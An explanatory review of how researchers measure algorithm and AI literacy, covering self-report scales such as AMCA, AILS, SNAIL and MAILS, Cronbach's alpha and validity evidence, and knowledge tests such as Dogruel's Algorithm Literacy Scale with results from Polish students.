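# Measuring algorithm literacy: self-rated awareness of machine learning and the habit of checking AI outputs

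## What is algorithm literacy, and how can it be measured?

Algorithm literacy is what people understand about the algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) systems they encounter, and how critically they treat what those systems produce. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires that ask people to describe themselves. A questionnaire might include the statement "I know what machine learning is". In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) gave adults in the United States the statement "I often check AI content to make sure it is correct and clear".

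Respondents rate how far they agree, typically from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7. These ratings cannot show whether someone who agrees strongly with both statements knows what machine learning is or has only met the phrase often enough for it to feel familiar. They also cannot show whether that person checks what a chatbot tells them or only believes that a sensible person would.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output, such as long division. *Algorithm literacy of Polish students of selected faculties in social sciences* repeats the features that the computer scientist Donald Knuth listed in 1973: an algorithm stops after a finite number of steps, each step is clearly defined and can be carried out, and there is an input and an output. Machine learning is a way of making such procedures without writing out the rules for the task. The programmer writes a program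 that adjusts many numbers until its results fit a set of examples, such as emails that people have already marked as spam. An AI output is whatever the finished system produces for its user, such as the order of posts in a feed, a film recommendation or a paragraph from a chatbot.

### From media literacy to AI literacy

In *What is Algorithm Literacy?*, Dogruel (2021) built a definition from four older areas of research. The broadest was media literacy. In 1996 the German scholar Baacke had divided competence with media into criticising them, knowing how they work, using them and making them. Research on digital literacy added the skill of finding and judging information online, and work on "new media literacy" dealt with taking part in the social web. Dogruel also drew on privacy literacy, because the algorithms people meet online use personal data.

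Algorithms became a research subject of their own when researchers began asking how people understood social media feeds. Work on Facebook's news feed in 2015 found that some users did not realise software was choosing and ordering the posts they saw. Dogruel's interviews with German internet users aged 17 to 70 also found uneven awareness. Most knew that advertising was based on their earlier browsing. One 70-year-old man described looking for a Spanish red wine and seeing it in an advertisement a day later. Fewer knew that algorithms also selected their news or were used in navigation services, and some had heard the word "algorithm" but could not say what it meant.

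The field has grown quickly since 2018. *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) reviews 169 publications and suggests two causes for the growth: the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data and the rise of TikTok. About 57 percent of the publications used qualitative methods, mostly interviews, while 22.5 percent used quantitative methods such as surveys and experiments. Interviews are good for bringing out "folk theories", users' own explanations of why a feed shows what it shows. These theories can guide what people do online even when they are quite wrong.

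Researchers often cannot tell whether a user's understanding of an algorithm is wrong. Of the 169 publications, 117 dealt with what users think or know about algorithms, and 102 of those recorded users' own understanding without comparing it to any outside standard. Only 15 used a factual benchmark. Gagrčin and colleagues attribute this to a missing "ground truth", because companies keep their ranking systems secret, the code keeps changing, and every platform works differently. A researcher therefore cannot mark a user's account of TikTok's ranking formula as right or wrong, but can check more general beliefs, such as the belief that Facebook's feed is the same for everybody or that algorithms are free of bias. Gagrčin and colleagues want standard measures built on undisputed facts of this kind, which they compare to the traffic rules every driver has to learn before developing a personal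 style.

Dogruel's scheme has four dimensions, two concerned with thinking and two with behaviour:

- *Awareness and knowledge* covers whether users can tell that a service employs algorithms, and what they understand of the types, functions and scope of algorithms in general.
- *Critical evaluation* is the ability to reflect on the opportunities and risks that algorithms bring, for oneself and for society.
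- *Coping behaviour* is what people do about algorithms, such as deleting cookies, comparing the results of several search engines or deliberately feeding a system misleading clicks.
- *Creation and design* is the ability to modify algorithms or write new ones. Dogruel would gauge it through programming skills, and did not expect most internet users to have them.

The term "AI literacy" developed alongside this work, largely among educators. *Developing a holistic AI literacy assessment matrix* (Knoth, Decker and colleagues, 2024) credits Kandlhofer and colleagues with first discussing it, by analogy with reading and writing. The definition that came into common use is from *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which reviewed 150 documents, from conference papers to university syllabuses. It defines AI literacy as a set of competencies with which people can "critically evaluate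 AI technologies", communicate and collaborate effectively with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. The framework groups these competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. In Long and Magerko's view, AI literacy requires digital literacy but not the ability to program.

AI literacy is broader than algorithm literacy because it includes skilled use and collaboration, but the two overlap so much that many AI literacy scales measure the same things. Readers also can't rely on the label to know what a study measured. The scoping review *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers* found seven studies that measured AI literacy without defining it, so readers had to infer the meaning from the questions.

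Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce new text or images, then made verification central to algorithm literacy, where it had been one coping strategy among several. A chatbot composes its own answers instead of ranking other people's posts as a feed does, and Lau and colleagues stress that these answers can read fluently and logically while leaving things out or inventing them. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, the newest overview of the instruments, treats verification as a separate domain covering what users do when an AI output contains a claim. Verí distinguishes this from knowledge and use of AI, from how much people rely on AI, and from the control of AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

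### Awareness, knowledge and checking

Three parts of algorithm literacy matter most for measurement. *Awareness* is recognising that a particular service uses an algorithm. *Knowledge* is understanding what algorithms and machine learning systems are and how they generally work. *Checking* is verifying an AI output before relying on it, for instance by looking for the same claim elsewhere, opening the references it cites or asking someone who knows the field. Checking is narrower than Dogruel's critical evaluation, because a person can worry about how algorithms affect public debate without ever looking up a source. It also includes some of what Dogruel classifies as coping, such as running the same search on two engines.

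People can be strong in one dimension of algorithm literacy and weak in another. Dogruel treats the dimensions as layers, reasonably, because nobody can evaluate or counteract an algorithm they have not noticed. Awareness is therefore necessary for the rest but not sufficient. Verí points out that well-informed users can still trust AI at the wrong moments, while others with little technical knowledge check its answers conscientiously. With chatbots, awareness hardly differs between users, since anyone who opens ChatGPT knows that they are dealing with AI.

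Researchers also need different methods to measure knowledge, evaluation and coping. Knowledge has right and wrong answers, so they can use a performance test, a set of questions or tasks scored as correct or incorrect. Dogruel recommends true-or-false and multiple-choice questions but warns that they go out of date. Dogruel's example, from 2021, was that algorithms could produce only fairly standardised texts, and a test that still scored this as correct would now penalise better-informed people. For evaluation, Dogruel suggests a self-report measure, in which people describe or rate themselves. Measuring skill in coping would require watching people act, but Dogruel accepts the coping strategies they use as a practical stand-in. Researchers can also study checking through self-report or observation. They can collect *reported checking*, which is what people say about how often or how carefully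 they verify AI outputs, or *observed checking*, which they record as it happens, for example by logging searches and clicks.

### From answers to a score

Awareness of machine learning and the habit of checking AI outputs are what psychologists call constructs, qualities that they cannot observe directly and have to infer from answers or behaviour. Each question or statement in a questionnaire or test is called an item. On an agreement scale, often called a Likert scale, respondents choose a number from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher usually averages the numbers into one score.

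*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) is an ordinary example, in which 121 participants rated themselves on eight AI-literacy items from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 4.94 for being able to identify the AI technology in the products they use, and 5.97 for always complying with ethical principles. One item was negatively worded, saying that the respondent is *never* alert to privacy and security issues, so the researchers reversed its scores to count disagreement as literacy. Even then, its correlation with the sum of the other items was only .19, and 15 people (12 percent) had agreed with it at 6 or 7. Some of them may really ignore privacy, but the researchers note that this pattern is common with negated items, and readers who skim past "never" would also produce it. The researchers also computed a score without that item, which averaged 5.17, well above the midpoint of 4.

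A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. To compute it, researchers measure how far above or below average each person is on both scores, in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread), then multiply each person's two distances and average the products. The correlation is positive if people who are high on one score tend to be high on the other, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of variation that the two scores have in common, so a correlation of .5 means they share a quarter of their variation.

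A correlation between self-ratings and performance does not show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. If every student in a class predicts a test mark exactly 20 points above the one they get, predictions and marks correlate perfectly, but every student is overconfident. Calibration is the agreement in level between how well people think they do and how well they actually do. Self-ratings can be poorly correlated with performance, poorly calibrated, or both.

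Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of related items in a long questionnaire. The method uses the correlations between all pairs of items to look for a small number of underlying qualities, called factors, that could explain them. Items whose answers rise and fall together belong to the same factor, and each item gets a loading, which measures how strongly it is tied to that factor. Laupichler, Aster and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy"*, found three such groups and named them Technical Understanding, Critical Appraisal and Practical Application. The statements about basic machine learning methods belong to the first group, according to *Medical students' AI literacy and attitudes towards AI*, which used the scale. Factor analysis can show that people answer the "technical" statements alike, but not whether they understand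 the technology.

Statistical criteria also affect which items end up in a scale. Lau and colleagues found three factors: verification, motivation to understand AI, and reflection on responsible AI. In reducing the scale to its final 13 items, they dropped one about checking whether AI information is still up to date, because it was tied to more than one factor. This made the statistics cleaner but removed a good example of checking.

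### Reliability, and what alpha leaves out

Reliability is how consistent a score is. One way to examine it is to give the same people the same questionnaire some weeks apart and correlate the results, which is called test-retest reliability. A much cheaper way needs only one sitting: see whether the items agree with one another. The usual figure for this internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it depends on two things, the number of items k and the mean correlation between them, r:

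alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Take five items with a mean correlation of .6. The formula gives 3 / 3.4, or .88, which most researchers would call good.

Suppose each of the five items is scaled to have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, with .6 coming from a part that all five share and .4 from a part specific to that item. Adding up the five answers counts the shared part five times, which multiplies its variance by 5², giving 25 × .6 = 15. The specific parts are unrelated and partly cancel out, so they contribute only 5 × .4 = 2. The shared part therefore makes up 15 of the total 17, which is again .88.

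Actual surveys give results close to this example. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) reports an alpha of .90 for five self-rated AI-literacy items, and Lau and colleagues report .89 for their five verification items. *LLMs for health* (2026) reports .97 for eighteen items. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 10 to show how good they thought they were at tasks such as recognising an application that uses AI. Working the formula backwards gives a mean correlation between items of about .64, both for these eighteen items and for the five with an alpha of .90. By that estimate, the longer scale is no more coherent than the short one, and its alpha is higher because it has more items.

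Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of items, so a long scale can have a high alpha even when its items correlate weakly. Twenty items with a mean correlation of .3 have an alpha of .90, while three items with a mean correlation of .4 have an alpha of only .67. The twelve-item Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale has four subscales of three items each. *Artificial intelligence literacy, rather than artificial intelligence anxiety*, a survey of physiotherapy and rehabilitation students, found limited consistency in several of these subscales and based its main analyses on the total score.

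Alpha rises when answers to different items correlate, whatever the reason, so a high alpha doesn't show that the answers are true. The reason could be knowledge, since someone who understands machine learning should rate themselves high on all five items. It could also be confidence. If self-assured people give themselves 6s throughout and modest people give themselves 3s, the items correlate strongly even when both groups know equally little. Alpha also wouldn't change if every respondent exaggerated every answer by one point, because adding the same amount to every answer leaves the correlations unchanged. Showing that the answers are accurate takes evidence from outside the questionnaire.

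### Kinds of validity evidence

Validity is how well the evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a score, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, an average of people's ratings of their own skill may measure their confidence well but their skill poorly.

Evidence of *content* validity concerns whether the items cover the construct and nothing else. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* includes an item on how often people use generative AI products in its measure of AI literacy. Frequent use may well teach people something, but this item would also raise the scores of heavy users who believe everything they read. *Structural* evidence comes from factor analysis, which tests whether the answers fall into the groups that the theory predicts.

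A score should also correlate with measures of similar qualities (*convergent* evidence) and much less with measures of different ones (*discriminant* evidence). Lau and colleagues expected their scale to correlate with a general disposition towards critical thinking and with the enjoyment of hard thinking, but only weakly with liking AI or depending on it. This comparison is sound but limited, because the convergent measures were also self-ratings, and a person who overrates themselves on one questionnaire will probably do so on the next. Convergence with a test or with recorded behaviour is stronger evidence, though it is harder to get.

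*Criterion* evidence compares scores on the scale with an outside outcome. Lau and colleagues tried several outcomes, first predicting that people with high scores would do better on a short test of cognitive reflection. Its questions invite a quick wrong answer, such as how many sheep a farmer has left if he has 15 and all but 8 die. Among 376 adults, the scale explained about 1 percent of the variation in test results, and people with higher scores did slightly worse. The team argues that such tests mostly measure numeracy and general intelligence, which is plausible, though they offered this argument after seeing the result. In a separate study, people with higher scores used verification strategies more often and in greater variety, reflected more deeply about responsible AI, and judged more accurately whether a chatbot's statements were true. Judging a chatbot's statements is much closer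 to what the scale is meant to measure than cognitive reflection is, so that result should count for more.

Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying level have the same expected score whatever group they belong to. If men and women with equal knowledge interpret "I know what machine learning is" differently, a gap between their average scores may come from the wording rather than a difference in knowledge.

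Researchers have collected these kinds of evidence very unevenly. Lintner (2024), in *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, found 16 scales, 13 based on self-report and three on performance. The scales had good evidence for structure and internal consistency, which researchers can compute from a single round of answers. Few had been tested for content validity, stability over time or relations with other measures, and none for whether they work the same way across cultures. Studies that have since compared self-ratings with test scores have found very little agreement between them.

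## How do surveys measure awareness of algorithms and machine learning?

The first studies of algorithm awareness examined only whether people realised that software was choosing what they saw online. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* studied this with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They chose a sample that roughly matched the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. All but one participant used Facebook at least once a day.

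The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a story all her friends could see, and to say whether it would appear in their own News Feed. This avoided asking outright whether they knew about an algorithm. The researchers also asked whether participants ever missed stories they would have liked to see, and why. The reason matters because someone who expects to miss Sarah's story may only mean that they scroll too fast.

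The researchers classed 25 of the 40 participants (62.5 percent) as unaware. These participants expected to find Sarah's story in their feed and blamed any missed posts on their own scrolling or infrequent visits. The other 15 knew that Facebook filtered the feed and might leave the story out. Twelve of them had inferred this after noticing that they saw far more from some friends than from others.

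This method could detect awareness in participants who had never met the word "algorithm", and knowing the word was not enough to show awareness. Its main drawback is that it is hard to use with a large sample, since each laboratory session, in which participants also saw the posts that Facebook had hidden from them, lasted one to three hours. Even a random sample of 40 would leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and this sample was not random.

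### A direct question to a whole population

*Kjennskap til algoritmer* ("Familiarity with algorithms"; Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2021) reports two surveys of Norwegian web-panel members, with 1,558 respondents in 2016 and 1,624 in 2018. They weighted the answers to match the population by gender, age, region and education. Respondents rated how familiar they were with the use of algorithms to present recommendations, advertisements and content such as news feeds. The examples included Spotify and YouTube.

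| Self-rated familiarity | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 40.6% |
| Low | 12.8% | 20.8% |
| Some | 20.4% | 26.2% |
| High | 6.4% | 9.8% |
| Very high | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The share with no familiarity fell by almost 18 points in two years. Gran and colleagues suspect the cause was publicity around new European privacy rules and the Cambridge Analytica affair, both in 2018, but their data cannot confirm this. It is also unclear whether people learned that software selects their content or came across the word "algorithm" in the news. The largest increase was in the "low" category, as one would expect if many people had newly heard of algorithms without learning much about them.

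Gran and colleagues named the phenomenon on purpose because they also wanted to know whether people were familiar with the term. They acknowledge that some respondents may have known it by another name, and that the answers may reflect self-confidence as much as familiarity. In 2018, 33.5 percent of men and 47.9 percent of women reported no familiarity, but the researchers could not say whether the difference arose because men were more interested in technology or more inclined to boast.

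The ratings were probably not just noise. Grant (2021) notes in *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware*, a summary of the team's English-language article, that people who reported more awareness held more definite opinions for or against algorithmic recommendations. Those who reported low awareness more often answered "neutral" or "I don't know". This is what we would expect if the ratings reflected real awareness, since people who have barely heard of something usually have no firm view of it. The same pattern could appear if cautious people chose the cautious answer to both questions.

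The figures of 62.5 percent for Facebook users and 58.2 percent for Norwegians a year later measure different things, so together they don't show that about three in five people were unaware of algorithms. An Illinois participant who had compared friends' posts could truthfully have told a Norwegian interviewer that they had no familiarity with algorithms. A Norwegian who had read about algorithms in the newspaper could still have expected to see everything a friend posted.

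### Four scales and their items

Since 2021, researchers have mostly replaced single questions with scales of ten or more items. Four of these scales cover most of what surveys now measure as awareness and literacy.

| Scale | Items | Answers | Groups of items | First validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMCA | 13 | 1 to 5, "not at all aware" to "completely aware" | Content filtering, automated decisions, interplay of user and algorithm, ethics | Facebook, YouTube and Netflix |
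| AILS | 12 | 1 to 7, agreement | Awareness, use, evaluation, ethics | 325 people |
| SNAIL | 31 | 1 to 7, agreement | Technical understanding, critical appraisal, practical application | 415 adults who were not AI experts |
| MAILS | 34 | 0 to 10, strength of ability | AI literacy, creating AI, self-efficacy, self-competency | 300 German-speaking adults |

The Algorithmic Media Content Awareness (AMCA) scale is closest to the early studies. Zarouali, Boerman and de Vreese (2021), in *Is this recommended by an algorithm?*, wrote its items with blanks for the platform and the kind of content. For Netflix, the first item reads "Algorithms are used to recommend films to me on Netflix", and respondents rate how aware they are of this. Other items cover whether algorithms put some content above the rest, whether recommendations depend on the user's online behaviour, and whether they can carry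 human prejudices and stereotypes.

Each AMCA item therefore contains the fact it is meant to measure. A person who has never thought about Netflix's recommendations learns about the algorithm from the item and must then decide how aware of it they were before reading it. Eslami and colleagues had avoided this problem by asking about Sarah. The published items also include no false statements, so a respondent who marks 5 throughout gets the highest score. One item, which says that algorithms "do not require human judgments" in deciding what to show, is debatable. Someone who knows that engineers choose what a ranking system should maximise might well hesitate over it and would lose points.

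Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş (2024), in *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness*, tested a translation with 414 students at one Turkish university. Factor analysis supported the same four groups of items, and alpha for the whole scale was .90. Of the four filtering items, the one about other people seeing different content from oneself had the lowest correlation with the rest of its group (.46), and alpha would have been slightly higher without it. Yet this item is the closest of the four to a belief that researchers could mark right or wrong. Its clumsy English wording may explain the low correlation, or people may know that a platform recommends things to them without having thought about what it shows to others.

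The Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale (AILS) covers AI in general. In *Measuring user competence in using artificial intelligence*, Wang, Rau and Yuan (2023) drafted 65 items on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics, narrowed them to 31, and ended with 12. The best-known awareness item is "I can distinguish between smart devices and non-smart devices". Respondents also rate whether they can work more efficiently with AI applications (use), whether they can judge an application's capabilities and limitations after using it for a while (evaluation), and whether they are "always alert to the abuse of AI technology" (ethics).

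Researchers usually reverse the scores on three negatively worded items, then add the 12 answers into a total between 12 and 84, as in *Mechanisms of nurses’ AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing*. The total combines different qualities, so a nurse who marks 7 on the three use items and 3 on the three awareness items gets the same total as a colleague with the opposite pattern, if their other answers match. A quarter of the possible points come from ethics items, which are partly about how well a person behaves.

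The AILS is the instrument that researchers most often choose for students. The scoping review *On the Measurement of AI Literacy Among Students in Higher Education* found it to be the most frequent measure among 39 studies. What respondents actually read under that name varies a good deal:

- In *Turkish adaptation of the Artificial Intelligence Self-Efficacy Scale (AISES)*, the smart devices have become "intelligent devices".
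- The students in *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education* rated whether they could recognise the AI in their educational software.
- An item in *Generative AI technostress and learning engagement among Chinese university students* is about understanding the functions and limitations of generative AI, a much larger claim than telling devices apart.
- *Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* used five answer options in place of seven.

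Each change makes sense in its own setting, but the studies' averages can't be compared directly because they come from different versions of the measure.

SNAIL, a scale for non-experts by Laupichler and colleagues, focuses on machine learning more than the other three scales do. Its 31 items came from a Delphi study, in which experts comment on a draft list over several rounds until they largely agree. For the technical items, people rate how well they can describe or explain things such as how machine learning works.

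Many respondents readily say that they can't do what an item describes. Lintner calculated from the published data that more than 15 percent of the original sample picked the lowest possible answer on 14 of the 31 items, while no item had that many picking the highest. The average was 3.7 on a 1-to-7 range, just below the midpoint of 4. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher AILS average of 4.82 on the same range, from 400 students at a Chinese university in late 2025. The samples differ in age, country and year, so the gap may have several causes. One likely cause is the wording, since "I can explain" prompts respondents to imagine having to explain something.

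*MAILS*, the Meta AI Literacy Scale (Carolus, Koch and colleagues, 2023), is the longest scale and has the most parts. The researchers collected answers on 3 and 4 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. Participants rated each ability from 0 (hardly or not at all pronounced) to 10 (almost perfect). The first statistical model fitted badly, so the researchers dropped weak items and regrouped others, and they therefore describe the result as exploratory. In the final structure, 18 items measure AI literacy itself: six on using AI, six on knowing and understanding it, three on detecting it and three on ethics. Four items on creating AI form a separate group. The remaining 12 cover solving problems with AI, keeping up with it, resisting its influence and managing the emotions it causes.

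None of the 34 items mentions machine learning. The closest are "I know definitions of artificial intelligence" and a statement about knowing the topic's most important concepts. The other four items under "Know & Understand AI" are about judging AI's advantages, limitations and possible uses. The researchers had planned to group some of these with the items on creating AI, but in people's answers they grouped with the knowledge items.

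Koch and Carolus (2024), in *Meta-Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale*, cut the questionnaire to ten items, which changed what some of the scores mean. A single statement now measures "Understand AI", and it is about being able to assess the advantages and disadvantages of using AI. Both statements about concepts and definitions were removed, so someone can score 10 for understanding AI without claiming to know what it is. Internal consistency also can't be calculated for a score based on one item.

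### Hearing of it, recognising it, explaining it, feeling sure of it

The items in these scales make at least four different claims, and researchers call all of them awareness or literacy.

*Having heard of something* is the weakest claim. The Norwegian question mostly measures this, and so do the AMCA items, although AMCA respondents also accept a particular fact about a platform. *Recognising* AI means picking it out in a particular case, as in the AILS item on smart devices and the MAILS statement "I can tell if I am dealing with an application based on artificial intelligence". *Explaining* AI, as in the technical items of SNAIL, means being able to give an account that somebody else could judge. Finally, people can *feel confident* about dealing with AI, which MAILS measures with self-efficacy items such as "I can keep up with the latest innovations in AI applications".

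The Facebook users who worked out the filtering by comparing their friends' posts could recognise an algorithm, but perhaps none of them could have explained how one learns. A student who has just taken a statistics course may be able to explain how a model learns from examples but not know whether a given banking app contains one. People can feel confident whether they have both of these abilities, one or neither.

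Researchers can check people's claims to recognize AI by showing them a mixture of services and asking which use it, and can check their claims to understand it by asking for an explanation. Confidence has no correct answer to check against, but when people say they feel able to keep up with AI, that is direct evidence of how they feel, so a rating is a reasonable way to measure it.

Respondents seem to separate the claims only loosely. In the MAILS data, AI literacy and AI self-efficacy correlated at .93, or about 86 percent shared variation. This is a correlation between factors, after the statistical model has removed the noise in single items, so it is higher than a correlation between plain averages would be. In *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students*, the correlations between the four AILS dimensions ranged from .68 to .95, and the researchers used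 a single score instead of separate ones.

Either real ability or general self-confidence could produce such correlations, just as either could produce a high alpha. Wu and colleagues found a lower correlation, .52, between the AILS and a separate scale of AI self-efficacy, but that scale also includes items on whether talking to AI feels vivid and relaxing, which would lower the correlation. The study of creativity at least labels its score accurately, as "perceived AI literacy".

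### What is a smart device now?

Wang and colleagues wrote the AILS item "I can distinguish between smart devices and non-smart devices" before ChatGPT was released. At that time, the obvious examples of smart devices were speakers, watches and televisions with "smart" printed on the box.

Respondents who give the same rating may mean different things by it. Some may mean that they can read a product's label. Others may mean that they know which of their appliances connect to the internet, which is roughly what manufacturers mean by "smart" but is different from using AI. A smart plug that switches on a lamp when its owner taps a phone needs no machine learning. Others may mean that they can tell where an AI system is at work, which is presumably what the researchers hoped for.

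The distinction has also become less useful since, because AI now comes mostly as software and online services, inside search engines, word processors, phone cameras and customer-service chats. The same laptop can run a chatbot in one window and a plain calculator in another, so its owner learns little by classifying it as an AI or non-AI device. A well-informed person might give a low rating on this item because they know it is often impossible to tell from the outside whether a program contains a trained model. Someone who still pictures AI as a talking speaker would find the item easy. A high rating could therefore reflect an outdated idea of AI as easily as a current one.

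The MAILS version, "I can distinguish devices that use AI from devices that do not", is better because it specifically mentions AI, but the answer still depends on what the respondent counts as AI. Almost 20 percent of MAILS participants said they had never used AI in everyday life, education or work, though they also rated how well they could detect it. The researchers recruited participants through an online platform in 2022, so most of this group had probably used a search engine, a spam filter or an online map. More likely, they had used AI without recognising it or took the term to mean something more advanced.

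A third detection item in MAILS is about telling an AI from a "real human". In November 2022, people probably took that to mean telephone menus and clumsy chat windows. Lintner points to research on deepfakes in which people were confident they could spot the fakes but could not.

### The evidence that is missing

Researchers would have found some of these problems if they had asked ordinary people what the items meant to them. Lintner's review, based on a search in June 2024, rates the scales by COSMIN, a set of standards from health research that puts content validity first. For a scale to meet the content validity standard, both experts and members of the intended population must have examined its items. Among the most important properties, Lintner found content validity missing most often.

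Nobody had consulted the intended population about the SNAIL or MAILS items, although experts had worked hard on the SNAIL items. There was positive evidence for the AILS, but Lintner rates the quality of that evidence as very low. Such checks can be modest. When Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş adapted AMCA, they went through the items with one computer scientist and seven students to look for misunderstandings, then adjusted several items.

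No study reported measurement error, the amount a person's score varies when nothing about the person has changed. Without it, a teacher whose class average rises from 4.8 to 5.1 after a course cannot tell whether the students improved or the scores varied by chance. There was some evidence that SNAIL scores are stable over time, but it came from a small sample.

Lintner did not rate criterion validity, because there was no accepted measure of AI literacy to serve as the criterion. Lintner found "high positive evidence" for the construct validity of both the AILS and MAILS, but under COSMIN a scale can earn that rating by correlating with a similar scale or by separating groups that ought to differ. The rating does not mean that high scorers had shown they knew more. Lintner recommends the AILS, which includes smart devices in its questions, as the scale with the most robust evidence for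 the general population. That is a fair reading of the table, but there was little to choose from. Lintner names doing the ratings alone as a limitation and calls for studies that compare self-reports with performance tests.

### Why researchers keep using self-reports

The most obvious reason to use self-report scales is their low cost. Carolus and colleagues recruited 300 participants within two days and paid them £3 each, £900 in total. A team using Eslami and colleagues' method would need several hundred hours in a laboratory to question 300 people. Self-report scales of ten or twelve items are also short enough to add to a survey on another topic, such as anxiety or motivation, in which literacy is only one of several variables. Many AILS studies are of this type.

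Respondents can answer factual statements about AI as fast as they can rate themselves, which weakens the argument that self-ratings save time. By Lintner's figures, people took on average 5 minutes 39 seconds for the 31 self-rating items of SNAIL, or about 11 seconds per item. They took 8 minutes 51 seconds for a test with 56 true-or-false statements, which is between 9 and 10 seconds per item. Factual tests do take researchers more work, because they have to write questions with defensible answers and replace them as AI changes, while a self-rating item such as "I can use AI applications" has no answer key to update.

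Self-reports also spare respondents the embarrassment of a wrong answer. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks can simply mark 2, and is less likely to abandon the survey. But the same person can mark 6, and the questionnaire has no way to detect the error.

A test question about a particular product or law may make no sense in another country, while "I can" statements appear to translate well. The AILS has been validated in Turkish twice, and the AMCA has two Turkish versions. The first appeared in 2024. Karakoç Keskin and Demirel (2025) published the second in *Algoritmik Medya İçeriği Farkındalık Ölçeğinin (AMCA-scale) Türkçe Uyarlaması* and tested it on Netflix, Instagram and YouTube. But translation can change what a scale measures. The 2024 version replaced the blank for a named platform with "on social media", so respondents rate their awareness of all social media services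 together rather than of any one. The translators also struggled with "human judgments" and "prejudices and stereotypes", and consulted a linguist and two measurement specialists.

Carolus and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using self-ratings. They concede that tests tend to be more objective and observation more valid, but they draw on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions depend partly on whether they believe they can do something, whatever their actual skill. An employer who wants to know which staff will try a new AI tool may therefore learn more from their confidence than from their test scores. This is a good argument for measuring perceived competence and for labelling the result as such. However, the same paper also proposes using the questionnaire to select personnel and find gaps in skill and knowledge, and for those purposes an employer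 needs to know what people can actually do.

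## How is knowledge of algorithms and machine learning tested?

Researchers measure what people actually know with performance tests, which they score against an answer key. In 2022, Leyla Dogruel, Philipp Masur and Sven Joeckel published one of the first such tests for algorithms in general, the Algorithm Literacy Scale for Internet Users. It covers only awareness and knowledge, the first of Dogruel's four dimensions, partly because the team doubted that standard questions could capture behaviour.

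### From 46 items to 22

The team began with 46 items, 20 on awareness of where algorithms operate and 26 on how they work. For the awareness items, respondents marked which purposes and products in a set of lists involve algorithms. Unlike the AMCA items, these did not state the fact in question. The lists also included decoys the team considered free of algorithms, such as printed magazines and film production, so anyone who marked everything would lose points.

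In July 2019, 331 German internet users tried out the items, and 97 percent knew that algorithms do not use "our dreams" as data. The team dropped that item because a question that nearly everyone gets right can't separate people who know a lot from people who know little. They also dropped items that matched others in difficulty and some whose answers were too erratic for their statistical model, which left 32 items.

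In October 2019, 1,041 German internet users answered the 32 items, with quotas for age, gender and education based on the German population. Every item now had an "I don't know" option, so people without an answer did not have to guess. After more cuts, the final scale had 11 awareness items and 11 knowledge items. On average, respondents got 6.21 of the awareness items and 5.14 of the knowledge items right. The two scores correlated at .70, so people who knew more about where algorithms operate also tended to know more about how they work.

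The team then checked the scores against three short scenarios. In one, a YouTube user is watching a folk singer with autoplay on, and respondents choose which of two videos will probably play next. In another, a man who bought a trekking backpack keeps seeing advertisements for trekking gear and wants them to stop. Deleting cookies would help, but restarting the computer would not. People with higher scores on either half of the test were more likely to answer these two scenarios correctly. However, the scenarios involved imaginary users, and the team did not observe how respondents dealt with their own advertisements.

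### Unclear items and a one-sided key

*Algorithm literacy of Polish students of selected faculties in social sciences* reports how 47 final-year bachelor's students in Warsaw and Łódź did on a translated version of the test. The researchers also asked the students which items were unclear. The table gives eight of the 22 items, some shortened.

| Item | Correct answer | Students who got it right |
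|---|---|---|
| *Awareness* | | |
| Algorithms make product recommendations | Yes | 100% |
| Internet browsers are a source of data for algorithms | Yes | 98% |
| Cell phone towers are a source of data for algorithms | Yes | 34% |
| Algorithms create weather forecasts | Yes | 26% |
| *Knowledge* | | |
| Algorithms are able to think like human beings | False | 98% |
| The database used by an algorithm is not decisive in determining its quality | False | 72% |
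| Algorithms can develop in a completely different direction from the intended one | True | 45% |
| Some media companies already have algorithms write routine content such as traffic reports | True | 34% |

A student guessing between the two answers would be right half the time. Only 12 of the 47 were right about weather forecasts, so most of them believed, rather than guessed, that algorithms play no part. Forecasts come from computer simulations, which are algorithms. All 47 knew about product recommendations, and 46 knew about personalised advertising. For many of these students, "algorithm" may mean the software that decides what they see online. If so, their wrong answers reflected a difference in how people use the word rather than ignorance about forecasting.

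The item about the database comes closest to machine learning. It tests whether people understand that a system that learns from examples can be no better than those examples. A spam filter trained on badly labelled emails, for instance, will sort badly however good its code is. But the statement says "an algorithm", and some algorithms, such as long division, don't use a database. A student who notices this could hesitate over the item, while a less careful student answers it correctly.

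The Polish researchers found several other items ambiguous. One false statement is that algorithms recognise incomplete search results and correct themselves. In a pilot study, most people thought this referred to a search engine's autocorrect, but Dogruel's team had meant that an algorithm judges the quality of its results and adjusts. Another item is that users can influence algorithms through their behaviour online, but it doesn't specify whether they influence the code or only the results. The phrase "think like human beings" might mean working as a brain does, which the Polish researchers call absolutely untrue, or doing things that take intelligence in humans, which they accept as true.

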